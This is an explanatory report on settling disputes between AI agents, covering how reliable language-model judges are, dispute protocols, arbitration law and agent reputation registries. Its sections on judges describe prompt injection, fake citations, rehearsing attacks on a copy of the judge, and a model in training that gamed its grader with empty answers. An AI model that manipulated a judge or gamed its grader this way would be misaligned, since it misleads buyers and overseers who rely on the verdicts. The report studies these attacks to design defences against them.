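An error rate measured on ordinary cases will usually underestimate how often a language-model judge errs in real disputes, where the parties choose the evidence and one of them gains from a mistake. A seller that delivered a bad address file can test several samples from it and submit only the one with the best result. If the seller knows which language model will decide the case, it can also run that model and try out different statements before submitting one.

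A seller can defeat even a good judge by rehearsing on a copy of it. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a bad file 5% of the time, depending on details of the seller's statement. If the seller tries 20 statements on the copy, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. A bond won't deter this seller, because it can contest only the disputes it expects to win. The earlier formula, which gives a minimum bond of $1.11 for a 5% error rate, assumes that a cheating seller can't predict the ruling.

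### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and the evidence in the same stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in the evidence as if it were an instruction. Planting such sentences is called prompt injection. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took the worse of two answers, added a note addressed to the evaluator, and counted how often judges that had been right changed their verdicts. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers injections against models that generate compliance documents. Like judges, these models have to read text that someone hostile may have written.

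| Task | Model | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer | Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| Choosing the better answer | GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| Choosing the better answer | GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Choosing the better answer | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Choosing the better answer | Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 77.3% |
| Generating compliance documents | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
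| Generating compliance documents | GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Generating compliance documents | Three small open models | 84–90% |

The leading models did well in the first test, but Subramanian used fixed notes instead of adapting them to each judge, so a party that rehearsed against the judge might do better. The average for Claude Sonnet 5 also doesn't show its weakness to one kind of injection. Injections that tried to override its instructions never succeeded, but 45% of those meant to falsify content did, and a dishonest party to a dispute would want to falsify content.

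Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which cost little to run because they output only probabilities, not text. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of them and 17–49% for the other nine. When nobody interfered, the most vulnerable model, Mercury-Decide, was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. A platform that chose its judge by ordinary accuracy could therefore easily pick one for which the note reverses about half of correct verdicts.

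Breaking the decision into a checklist of narrow questions made all but one of the vulnerable decision models harder to fool. But for DReX-Max, which had resisted the note completely, the checklist raised the success rate of a different injection from 5% to 22%. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an earlier study in which attackers got past individual defences 32–67% of the time.

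### Empty answers that pass

Some language-model judges approve answers that have no substance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this while using a language model to grade the work of a model they were training. Without being told to cheat, the model in training stopped solving the problems and wrote only short introductory phrases, which the grader kept accepting. An agent that learns from the disputes it wins and loses could discover a judge's weaknesses in the same way.

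The researchers then submitted ten empty answers, such as punctuation marks and phrases that only announce a solution, to judges that had been given the correct answer. The last column of the table gives the worst result for any one of these empty answers on any of five question sets.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
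| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Retraining on data that included 20,000 examples of empty openings nearly removed the problem, even for phrases not in those examples. Letting the judge reason first and taking the majority of five attempts cut the larger Qwen model's average from 67% to 51% but raised the smaller one's from 13% to 40%.

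### False explanations that sound right

A dishonest party can also mislead a judge by explaining its answer, even without skill at persuasion. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer to judge. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 29.7% of those with an ordinary one. Explanations that used dedicated persuasion techniques had almost the same effect as ordinary ones.

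| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | With an ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the explanations made the judges more lenient in general and they also accepted more of the right answers. A platform that monitored only overall accuracy would therefore miss most of the harm to buyers who received bad work.

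On average, telling the judge to decide conservatively raised its rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling it to answer the question itself first raised rejection by 13%. The effect depended on the model. The conservative instruction improved one judge by 23 points and made another slightly worse.

False claims about sources and completed work can also sway judges. Subramanian found that fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts even for Claude Opus 5.5, which had almost never followed the hidden note. Some of that figure is doubtful, because most of the versions with an added quotation failed a check that the answer's content was unchanged. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's account of its reasoning, without changing its actions, raised false approvals by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style.

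Each side in a dispute can answer the other's false explanations, but one side may argue better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models argue 15 appeals that had divided human judges. They assigned the sides at random, so an advocate should have won half the time if only the merits counted. Stronger advocates won 58–71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest beat the weakest in about 67% of cases when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87% with DeepSeek's reasoning model.

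The figures suggest that a principal who pays for a better model will win more of the close disputes. They don't measure error, because these cases have no agreed right answer. A judge that is hard to persuade is not necessarily better. The smallest effect, 63%, came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, and Suttle and Lillis think that some such models can't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

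### Corrupting the evaluator

All these attacks work through the evidence. A party can also corrupt whoever runs the judge, in which case the model's accuracy doesn't matter. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents, identify four threats to the paid evaluators that some escrows use:

- **Bribery.** The seller secretly pays the evaluator to approve bad work.
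- **Sybil evaluators.** An attacker registers many evaluators to raise the chance that the system picks one of them.
- **Collusion with the provider.** One party runs both the seller and the evaluator, so no bribe is necessary.
- **Substitution.** An attacker sees an evaluator's assignment waiting to take effect on a public blockchain and gets its own transaction in first, installing a different evaluator.

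Mao and colleagues propose bonds for evaluators, randomly drawn committees, hardware that certifies evaluators' independence, and monitoring for unusual approval patterns. They did not test these measures, and they count collusion against escrow among the more speculative attacks in their survey.

The first two measures are demanding. Suppose a seller that delivered nothing keeps $20 if the evaluator approves, so it can offer a bribe of almost that much. If audits catch one false approval in ten, refusing is the better choice only if the evaluator would lose about $200 or more in bond and future fees when caught. Random selection fails if identities are cheap. Zhang and colleagues gave registration prices of 3 to 13 cents each, so an attacker could add 300 evaluators to an honest pool of 300 for $9 to $39 and control the majority on half of all panels.

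### What a panel adds

The earlier figures for panels of jurors rest on the assumption that jurors make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, if five judges are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 85% of the time.

Most panels will fall between these extremes. In a simple model, all five judges follow the same reading in some share of cases and are right or wrong together, while in the rest they err independently. The share of cases with a common reading is the correlation between their errors. The table also gives the minimum bond for a $20 dispute in which the winner takes the loser's bond.

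| Correlation of errors | Majority is right | Minimum bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 97.3% | $0.56 |
| 0.2 | 94.9% | $1.14 |
| 0.77 | 87.8% | $3.21 |
| 1 (identical) | 85% | $4.29 |

The two middle values come from research on forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. These values are only a rough guide to panels of judges, because forecast errors vary in size while a verdict is either right or wrong.

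Evidence from legal questions is also discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody knows beforehand which model will be best. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In a dispute between two parties, there is only one wrong winner to choose, so that figure matters less than whether judges fail on the same cases.

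Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. But some combinations of models share far fewer errors than others. In four example pairs from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the measure of shared wrong answers ranged from 0.02 to 0.47. A platform should therefore measure how often its judges fail together, because models from different brands can still make the same mistakes.

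Panels look more useful against manipulation than against honest error. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a study in which individual older models followed injected instructions 27–68% of the time, while panels of seven different models reduced this to as little as 10–19%. An attack has to work on four of the seven models to win a majority.

### A judge built on the same model as one party

An agent that runs the same model as the judge could benefit from the judge's self-preference and from mistakes the two share. The experiments on persuasion offer indirect evidence about self-preference. In Suttle and Lillis's study, the two advocates furthest apart were usually GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o. If GPT-5.1 strongly preferred its own arguments, the gap between them should have been wider when it was the judge. But the strongest advocate won 72% of the time when GPT-5.1 judged, about the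 same as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Cai and colleagues found that explanations by GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash misled judges almost equally on average.

Shared mistakes are harder to dismiss because models' errors are strongly correlated. If a seller honestly misreads "valid" as "correctly formatted", a judge running the same model may misread it the same way. To test for either advantage, a platform could give its judge identical cases and switch which side uses the judge's model.

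### Safeguards before the verdict

Structured evidence reduces how much the judge has to take on trust. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes that agents attach a standard record to each claim. The record gives the value, method and source for a measurement, or the exact words and a hash of the source for a quotation. A program then fetches the source and marks the claim as verified, rejected or unverifiable. This should catch many fake citations, but not a source that a party invented and published on its own website. Kadaboina checked the protocol's logic and code but did not test it in disputes.

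The evidence is better for narrowing the judge's question. Zhao and colleagues removed the original problem and asked the larger Qwen model only to compare an answer with the correct one. Its acceptance of empty answers fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning. In a dispute over addresses, a program could count how many sampled records a postal service recognises, and the judge would decide only what "valid" means.

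Keeping the choice of judge secret until the evidence is in makes it harder for the parties to rehearse attacks on it. The contract then can't name a single model, but it could name a pool of models and a fixed question, with the judge drawn at random. The benefit is limited because an attack that works on one model often works on others. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a study in which attacks transferred between open models 50–63% of the time.

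Debate before the judge gives an honest party a chance to expose a false claim, but Suttle and Lillis's results show that it also rewards the better advocate. A platform could reduce that advantage by giving both sides the same model to argue for them. The study didn't use cases with known answers, so it can't show whether debate leads judges to the truth.

### Audits and appeals

A platform can also audit a judge by mixing cases with known answers in with real disputes. Some of these cases should contain manipulation, because ordinary ones would not have revealed Mercury-Decide's weakness. The platform needs to measure the error rate separately for each side. It also needs a fair number of cases, since a judge that gets 15 out of 100 wrong could plausibly have a true error rate anywhere from 9% to 23%. Even a long audit won't expose an evaluator that takes bribes unless the sellers in the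 planted cases offer them.

Appeal to a person protects against instructions written for language models, because a person has no reason to obey them. But it is hard to choose which cases to send up. Subramanian tried sending a stronger model the cases in which a cheap judge was unsure. On one set of questions, passing on 17% of cases matched the stronger model's accuracy of 91.7%. On a harder set, passing on 41% still left accuracy three percentage points below the stronger model's. Nobody tried to mislead the judges in these tests, and a misled judge may still be confident. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, judges first labelled some answers "definitely incorrect", then changed 23% of those labels to "definitely correct" when the answers came with an explanation.

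The losing party therefore needs a right to appeal even when the judge is confident. The person who hears the appeal should look at the original evidence as well as the judge's reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) supports Posner's warning about such reasons. It reports that models often changed their verdicts because of superficial cues, such as a text's supposed source, without mentioning those cues.

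## Protocols and laws written for disputes between agents

Many of the safeguards for language-model judges work only if the parties agree to them before a dispute arises. Their contract has to specify what evidence counts, who judges, what the loser pays and whether anyone can appeal. Since 2025, several groups have published protocols (shared rules and message formats) that would let agents agree on these terms automatically. Most of these protocols are drafts or recent launches, and several come from firms that sell the services the protocols describe.

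### Who wrote them

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body, and the software firm Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* lists Google, IBM and the payment company Circle among the contributors. The standard is free to use, but its founders could profit from it because the AAA sells arbitration and Integra supplies software that connects companies to the protocol.

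Internet Court followed on 10 July. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), which discloses a business tie to a company it covers, attributes the court to a group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation. Internet Court links existing tools for identity, payment and escrow, and sends disputes to GenLayer's own network of language models or to the older services Kleros and UMA. Albert Castellana, who runs the company that built GenLayer and has a commercial interest in it, told Forbes Hrvatska in *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* that it could settle a $10,000 dispute for a few cents. The same article reports only limited use of the court so far, such as judging disputed images on a social platform.

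Two other designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. An individual draft is not a standard and expires after six months unless its author renews it. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) has an expiry date of 17 April 2026. Stone (2026) published a revised version of *ADRP*, short for Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, on 4 September. Kotecha's firm, Consulate, runs the first service built on his protocol. Under Stone's protocol, his firm, SwarmSync, would choose the pool of arbitrators.

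The remaining designs are at an earlier stage. *RFC: Procedure Manifests* is a proposal posted on an Ethereum developers' forum for readers to find faults in. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which proposes the bonds and panels described earlier, is a research framework, not a protocol that a programmer could implement directly. In October 2026 Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a plan for AI jurors or arbitrators to work with human ones on Arc, the company's blockchain. They would review disputed work by agents and decide whether to release payment. He did not describe the system as live, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026).

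| Design | Terms | Evidence | Judge | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Context Protocol | A document at a fixed web address | A hash of the terms, stored with the payment | The parties choose | The parties choose | Depends on the chosen provider |
| Internet Court (March 2026 version) | A statement to judge, with guidelines | Plain text, one submission per side | A panel of language models | The whole escrow goes to one side | Larger panels, for a bond |
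| Agentic Dispute Protocol | A reference to the contract | Signed and timestamped files | People, AI or both | Damages | No stage for it |
| ADRP | Tests that a program can run | Signed logs and files | A random draw from SwarmSync's pool | Release, refund or split | One, to five arbitrators |
| Procedure Manifests | A scored list of requirements | Only what the contract allows | Named models with fixed instructions | Fixed in the contract | Not a required term |

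### Proving what was agreed and what happened

The Legal Context Protocol deals mainly with contract terms. A company puts a small file at a standard address on its website, and the file links to the company's terms. The protocol requires only this link. A buyer's agent can download the terms and check their hash against the one quoted for the deal. If the hashes match, the agent pays and the hash goes into the payment record. Either side can later prove that its copy contains the agreed terms by hashing it and comparing the result with the record.

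For the address file, this would settle whether the contract required 98% or 95% valid records, but not what "valid" means. The American Arbitration Association itself states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable".

The Legal Context Protocol, which an arbitration body helped to write, lets companies add links to arbitration, escrow and other services. Its *Level 4* recommends this mainly for complex, high-value deals. For large numbers of small deals, it suggests that a trusted program check around the time of payment whether the seller delivered what it promised, because a dispute afterwards would cost too much.

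Kotecha's protocol concentrates on evidence. Each item needs a hash, a timestamp and a signature, and each step in the case includes the previous step's hash, so anyone can detect a later change. These records show who submitted what and when, but a seller can still sign and timestamp the most flattering of several samples. Stone makes a similar point about logs of an agent's work, which can prove that the agent took certain actions but not that the result satisfied the buyer.

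*internetcourt* (2026), Internet Court's early instructions for agents, describes a version that ran on a test network with pretend money. Each party could submit one piece of plain text, without files or links, and the example in the instructions sets a limit of 10,000 characters. In a dispute over an address file with 10,000 records, that is one character per record, so the judges would have to rely on what each side wrote about the file.

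### Who judges, and what happens when the judges disagree

On GenLayer, one model proposes a decision, and other models evaluate the case independently and decide by majority vote. Each vote stays secret until all are in. GenLayer justifies this by Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical argument for majority voting. The theorem assumes that voters' mistakes are independent, but language models often make the same mistakes, so it overstates how reliable the panel is.

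Anyone can appeal by posting a bond, but GenLayer's documents differ on who hears the appeal. One describes a fresh, larger panel, while *Appeals Process* says that new members join the original ones, doubling the panel each round, and the combined group reviews the new decision. Under the second arrangement, if a panel of five wrongly and unanimously favours the seller and its members keep to their view, the combined panel can only tie, even if all five newcomers disagree.

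Internet Court's March version could also return a verdict of "undetermined", which sent the money to whoever created the agreement. The sample guidelines tell the judges to lean toward this verdict when the evidence is ambiguous. They describe it as one in which neither party prevails, but a buyer who had created the agreement and funded the escrow would get a refund. That buyer would have good reason to keep the evidence unclear.

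Procedure Manifests deal with uncertainty more openly. Before the deal, both sides agree on which models will judge a dispute, their exact instructions, how many times each will run, how to combine the answers, and who wins if the answer is unclear. Either side can then run the judge before starting a dispute, which should prevent many disputes. But a dishonest seller can also practice against the judge, and one commenter on the forum warned that sellers would learn to satisfy the test instead of the contract's purpose.

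Other replies found more specific faults. One developer had used a language model to approve deliveries and found that about 4% of verdicts changed when he ran it again, all in borderline cases, which are the ones people dispute. Another reply showed that under the first draft, the same scores could award the money to either side. The draft ignored verdicts given with less than 70% confidence but did not specify how to combine the confidence from several runs. In the reply's example, one model gave confidence scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. The seller got paid if the scores were combined by their mean, 0.81, while the buyer got a refund if the median, 0.69, was used, because the verdict then fell below the threshold.

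The September revision of the *RFC* no longer uses the models' confidence. It treats any split panel as unresolved and applies the rule the parties agreed on for unclear cases. This removes the ambiguity but can leave many cases unresolved. If three models are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority is right 97% of the time, but all three are right only 73% of the time. If the seller loses unresolved cases, a seller with a good file would win only 73% of its disputes.

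### The address file under Stone's protocol

Stone's draft gives enough detail to follow a $20 dispute from start to finish. It covers only business deals within the United States. It has a class of instant deals that allows no disputes at all, so suppose the parties choose the next class up:

1. **Agreement.** Each principal signs a mandate that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. The contract lists tests that a program can run, such as whether the file has 10,000 correctly formatted records.
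2. **Delivery.** A program runs the tests while the buyer's $20 stays in escrow. If nobody objects within 72 hours, the seller gets the money.
3. **Warning.** The buyer's agent checks 100 addresses, finds four bad ones and alerts its principal. It cannot file a dispute itself.
4. **Filing.** The principal, or someone it authorised beforehand, files the dispute and pays 10% of the price, which is $2.
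5. **Ruling.** A random draw that anyone can verify picks AI arbitrators from the pool. They have four hours to release the money, refund it or split it. The evidence can include the whole address file, since the limit is 10 megabytes.
6. **Appeal.** Within 12 hours, either side can pay $3 to take the case to five new arbitrators. Four of them must agree, and their decision is final.

The 72 hours could easily run out before letters to bad addresses come back. The draft also has conflicting rules for a file that passes every test but is useless for mailing. One rule settles the case automatically when all the tests pass, and the other sends the case to arbitration when the complaint is that the work is unfit for its purpose.

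The fees do too little to discourage dishonest parties. A buyer that complains about a good file gains $20 if the arbitrators make a mistake. If it loses, it forfeits the $2 fee, or only $1 if it brought new evidence. Ignoring a small charge for the arbitrators, a false complaint is therefore profitable on average if they err in more than 9% of such cases, or 5% with new evidence. The seller posts no bond, so it has almost nothing to lose by defending a bad file.

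The panel's error rate depends partly on how many votes the buyer needs, which the draft leaves unclear. It describes the panel as "3 of 5" but requires four of five votes to override the record of delivery. Suppose each of the five arbitrators is right 80% of the time, independently. If the buyer needs three votes, a false complaint succeeds 5.8% of the time and a genuine one 94%. If the buyer needs four, those rates fall to 0.7% and 74%.

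To prevent harassment, Stone suggests capping a principal's disputes at 0.5% of its deals in any 30 days. A buyer would then need 200 deals a month to file one complaint, and a buyer whose supplier sent 5% bad files could contest only a tenth of the bad files.

Stone credits the design to a brainstorming session among AI agents. Two of the agents estimated the chance that a typical contract would contain good enough tests, one at 35–45% and the other at 25%. These figures are guesses, but Stone takes the problem seriously enough to call for a 90-day trial before launch and a tool that turns plain English into tests.

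### Whose contract it is

Since agents are not legal entities, the parties to a contract they make are their principals. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The commentary published with the act compares such a program to a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. It adds that courts may need to reconsider the act's definition of these programs if software becomes autonomous. A federal law, E-SIGN, also accepts contracts made by software, provided that the software's actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

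In 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A party cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the party knew or should have known this.

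Singapore's courts have decided a dispute between trading programs, *Quoine v B2C2*. In April 2017 a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the trader who had gained from them sued. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, it looked at what his programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody programmed the decision that caused the dispute.

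An example in Stone's draft shows how a protocol can depart from these rules. A business tells its agent to book a hotel in Portland, meaning the one in Oregon, and the agent books one in Portland, Maine, for $250. The arbitrators refund 70% of the price to the business. But the hotel supplied the room the agent ordered, and the misunderstanding was between the business and its own agent. Under the usual rule, the business would bear the whole loss unless the hotel knew or should have known of the mistake.

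### When a ruling counts as an award

A program can move money out of escrow without a court's permission. The law matters when the winner is owed more than the escrow holds, or when the loser sues to get the money back. A court will normally enforce a valid arbitration award without hearing the case again, but if the ruling does not qualify as one, the loser can ask a court to decide the contract dispute from the beginning.

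In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act makes a written agreement to arbitrate binding unless ordinary contract law gives a reason to cancel it. If the parties agreed that a court could enter judgment on the award, the winner has a year to ask the court to do so. The court can refuse if someone obtained the award by fraud, or if the arbitrators were corrupt or clearly biased, refused to hear important evidence, exceeded their powers or failed to reach a definite decision. It can't refuse because of an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. This makes arbitration quick, but if a language model were the arbitrator, a court would leave many of its errors uncorrected.

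The New York Convention of 1958 extends enforcement to awards from other countries. The winner must supply the award and a written arbitration agreement. Courts can refuse if the loser had no proper notice or no chance to present its case, if the panel was not the one the parties agreed on, or if enforcement would violate public policy. A page from the Legal Context Protocol advertises that awards under the AAA's rules are enforceable in more than 170 countries. That is broadly true of arbitration awards generally, subject to these exceptions.

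If an automated deadline releases escrow four hours after a seller's agent receives notice of a dispute, and the agent's principal hears nothing before then, a court might well find that the principal had no fair chance to respond. Kotecha promises "legally enforceable outcomes", but his draft says that binding rulings take effect under the "Federal Dispute Act", which does not exist. He presumably means the Federal Arbitration Act. Stone more cautiously tells users to get legal advice and forbids them to present his protocol as a guarantee that a court will compel arbitration.

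### Whether an AI can be the arbitrator

The Federal Arbitration Act does not define an arbitrator, so it neither clearly allows nor forbids an AI one. But its rules are written for someone who can summon witnesses and whose corruption or bias would be a reason to cancel the award. Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person with legal capacity, so a panel of language models could not issue an award in the Netherlands, and a court elsewhere might refuse to treat the panel's verdict as an award.

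The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025, beginning with construction disputes in which the parties had agreed to a decision based on documents alone. The software organises and summarises the claims and evidence, the parties check the summary, and the software then drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and signs the award.

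The signature makes the award look like any other, but the award's legal value depends on whether the arbitrator actually made the decision. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, filed in 2025, a consumer asked a federal court in California to cancel an award, alleging that the arbitrator had left the decision to ChatGPT. An arbitrator who signed hundreds of drafts a day would be open to the same complaint, and reviewing each draft carefully would cost more than a $20 dispute is worth.

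Parties can also avoid the question by using expert determination, which Kotecha's protocol allows, instead of calling the ruling an award. They agree in their contract to accept an expert's finding on a technical matter. An AI could plausibly be the expert on a question such as how many addresses receive mail. If the loser refused to pay, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract and could not use the New York Convention. This may not matter for small sums already in escrow.

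### Separate institutions or liable principals

Some lawyers think the simplest answer is to hold principals responsible and leave disputes to existing law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had misled a passenger about bereavement discounts, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. A principal that expects such rulings has a reason to choose a reliable agent and supervise it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argue in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that making software a legal person would weaken this incentive, because people could use the software to shield themselves from liability.

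Others doubt that liability is enough. Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), ask what institutions a market of agents would need, and discuss registered identities and a possible legal status for agents. Kolt thinks that monitoring and penalties may work poorly on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. He would still use liability, along with better ways to see what agents are doing. *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, from the American Arbitration Association, also argues that existing legal systems depend on knowing who took part and what they intended, though the association has a commercial interest in the argument.

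Liability rules and tribunals conflict less than they seem to, because they solve different problems. Liability rules establish who owes the $20, but a right to $20 is worth little if enforcing it costs $200. A cheap tribunal can fix that without making agents parties to the dispute. Stone's protocol, for example, lets only principals file. Liability also fails if nobody can find the principal, and a tribunal can then collect only the money that the agent has already put into escrow or a bond.

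Legal personality would help in that last case only if the agent had assets of its own. Otherwise, a principal could register an agent with $20, let it take on $2,000 of work and avoid liability when the agent failed. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold a minimum sum, but this would amount to a bond.

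## What agent reputation registries and escrows record in use

Most protocols for settling disputes between agents have had little use, but a shared register of agents and their ratings has been running on public blockchains since January 2026. It follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Singh (2026), in a guide for the software company Alchemy, says people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the proposal. Anyone can read the register, so researchers can check whether its ratings give a buyer good reason to trust a seller.

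### Three registries and a way to pay

ERC-8004 divides its work among three registries:

- **Identity.** Whoever registers an agent receives a numbered token and can link it to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
- **Reputation.** Other parties post numbers about the agent, with optional labels and a link to supporting evidence.
- **Validation.** The agent can ask an outside checker to test its work, and the checker posts a result.

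The identity token can be transferred like any other digital collectible, and the ratings stay attached to the token's number. A dishonest seller could therefore buy a good record instead of earning one, which is usually assumed to be impossible in the theory of reputation.

A buyer that received a bad address file can post a low score in the reputation registry, and the seller can attach a reply, such as proof of a refund. The buyer can then revoke its score, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it. This procedure may help the two agents settle, but nobody decides which of them is right.

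Many agents pay through a separate protocol called x402, named after "402 Payment Required", a long-unused web server response code. When an agent requests something, the server responds with code 402 and a price. The agent repeats its request with a signed authorisation to transfer USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. A company called a facilitator then submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The money goes directly to the seller and the facilitator does not refund it, so a buyer that pays $20 for a worthless file has no equivalent of a card chargeback.

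### Who may leave a rating

The original draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required a seller to authorise a buyer's feedback when accepting the job. A later draft on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live registry has neither restriction. Any address can rate an agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators, and the score can be almost any number, positive or negative.

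Removing the authorisation is partly justified, because a seller that chooses its reviewers can exclude the buyers it cheats. Authorisation also never stopped a seller from approving its own false identities, as the later draft acknowledges. But without authorisation, a rival that never bought anything can ruin a seller's score.

### Registrations without agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, measures the system on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026.

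| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

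Of more than 173,000 registrations, only about 12,000 had a valid file that listed a service. The study's abstract calls these services live, but the analysis checked only that the file listed one, so the number of working agents could be lower. More than half of the Ethereum registrations had no file at all. The same description, of a trading agent with "on-chain reputation", appeared for 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC.

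Some of the empty registrations have an innocent explanation. One platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents in bulk and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. An owner may also reserve an identity before the agent is ready. But 92% of the Ethereum owners who added a file after registering did so within a day, which suggests that most of the empty registrations will stay empty. The validation registry was not in use on any of the three networks during the study, so buyers could rely only on ratings.

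### Four tests for a reputation score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it, and conclude that the registry meets none of them.

Ratings can be compared only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. The registry deliberately lets people use the score field for anything, including star ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 scores exceeded 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Filtering by label doesn't solve the problem, because some reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100.

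A few hostile ratings also must not be able to move the score at will. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one further rating can bring the average to any target τ if its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm

Suppose a seller of address files has nine honest ratings that average 60, and buyers trust only sellers that score 90 or more. A single rating of 360 (10 × 90 − 9 × 60) raises the seller's average to 90. Honest ratings offer little protection against a single extreme rating. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

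Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 makes it harder for the seller to raise its average, since it now needs 27 ratings of 100 to reach 90. But the limit protects honest sellers much less. If a good seller has nine ratings that average 95, one rating of zero cuts its average to 85.5 and buyers stop trusting it. Most real agents also have so few ratings that their scores are easy to inflate. Among scores that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the typical agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90.

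The third condition is that each rating should come from a real interaction. Almost no feedback included evidence of one, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses. The other reviewers may still have been honest, since a monitoring service can test whether an agent responds without buying anything from it, and many of the labels on Base concern risk assessments instead of purchases. But a buyer can't learn from such ratings whether the seller delivers what people pay for.

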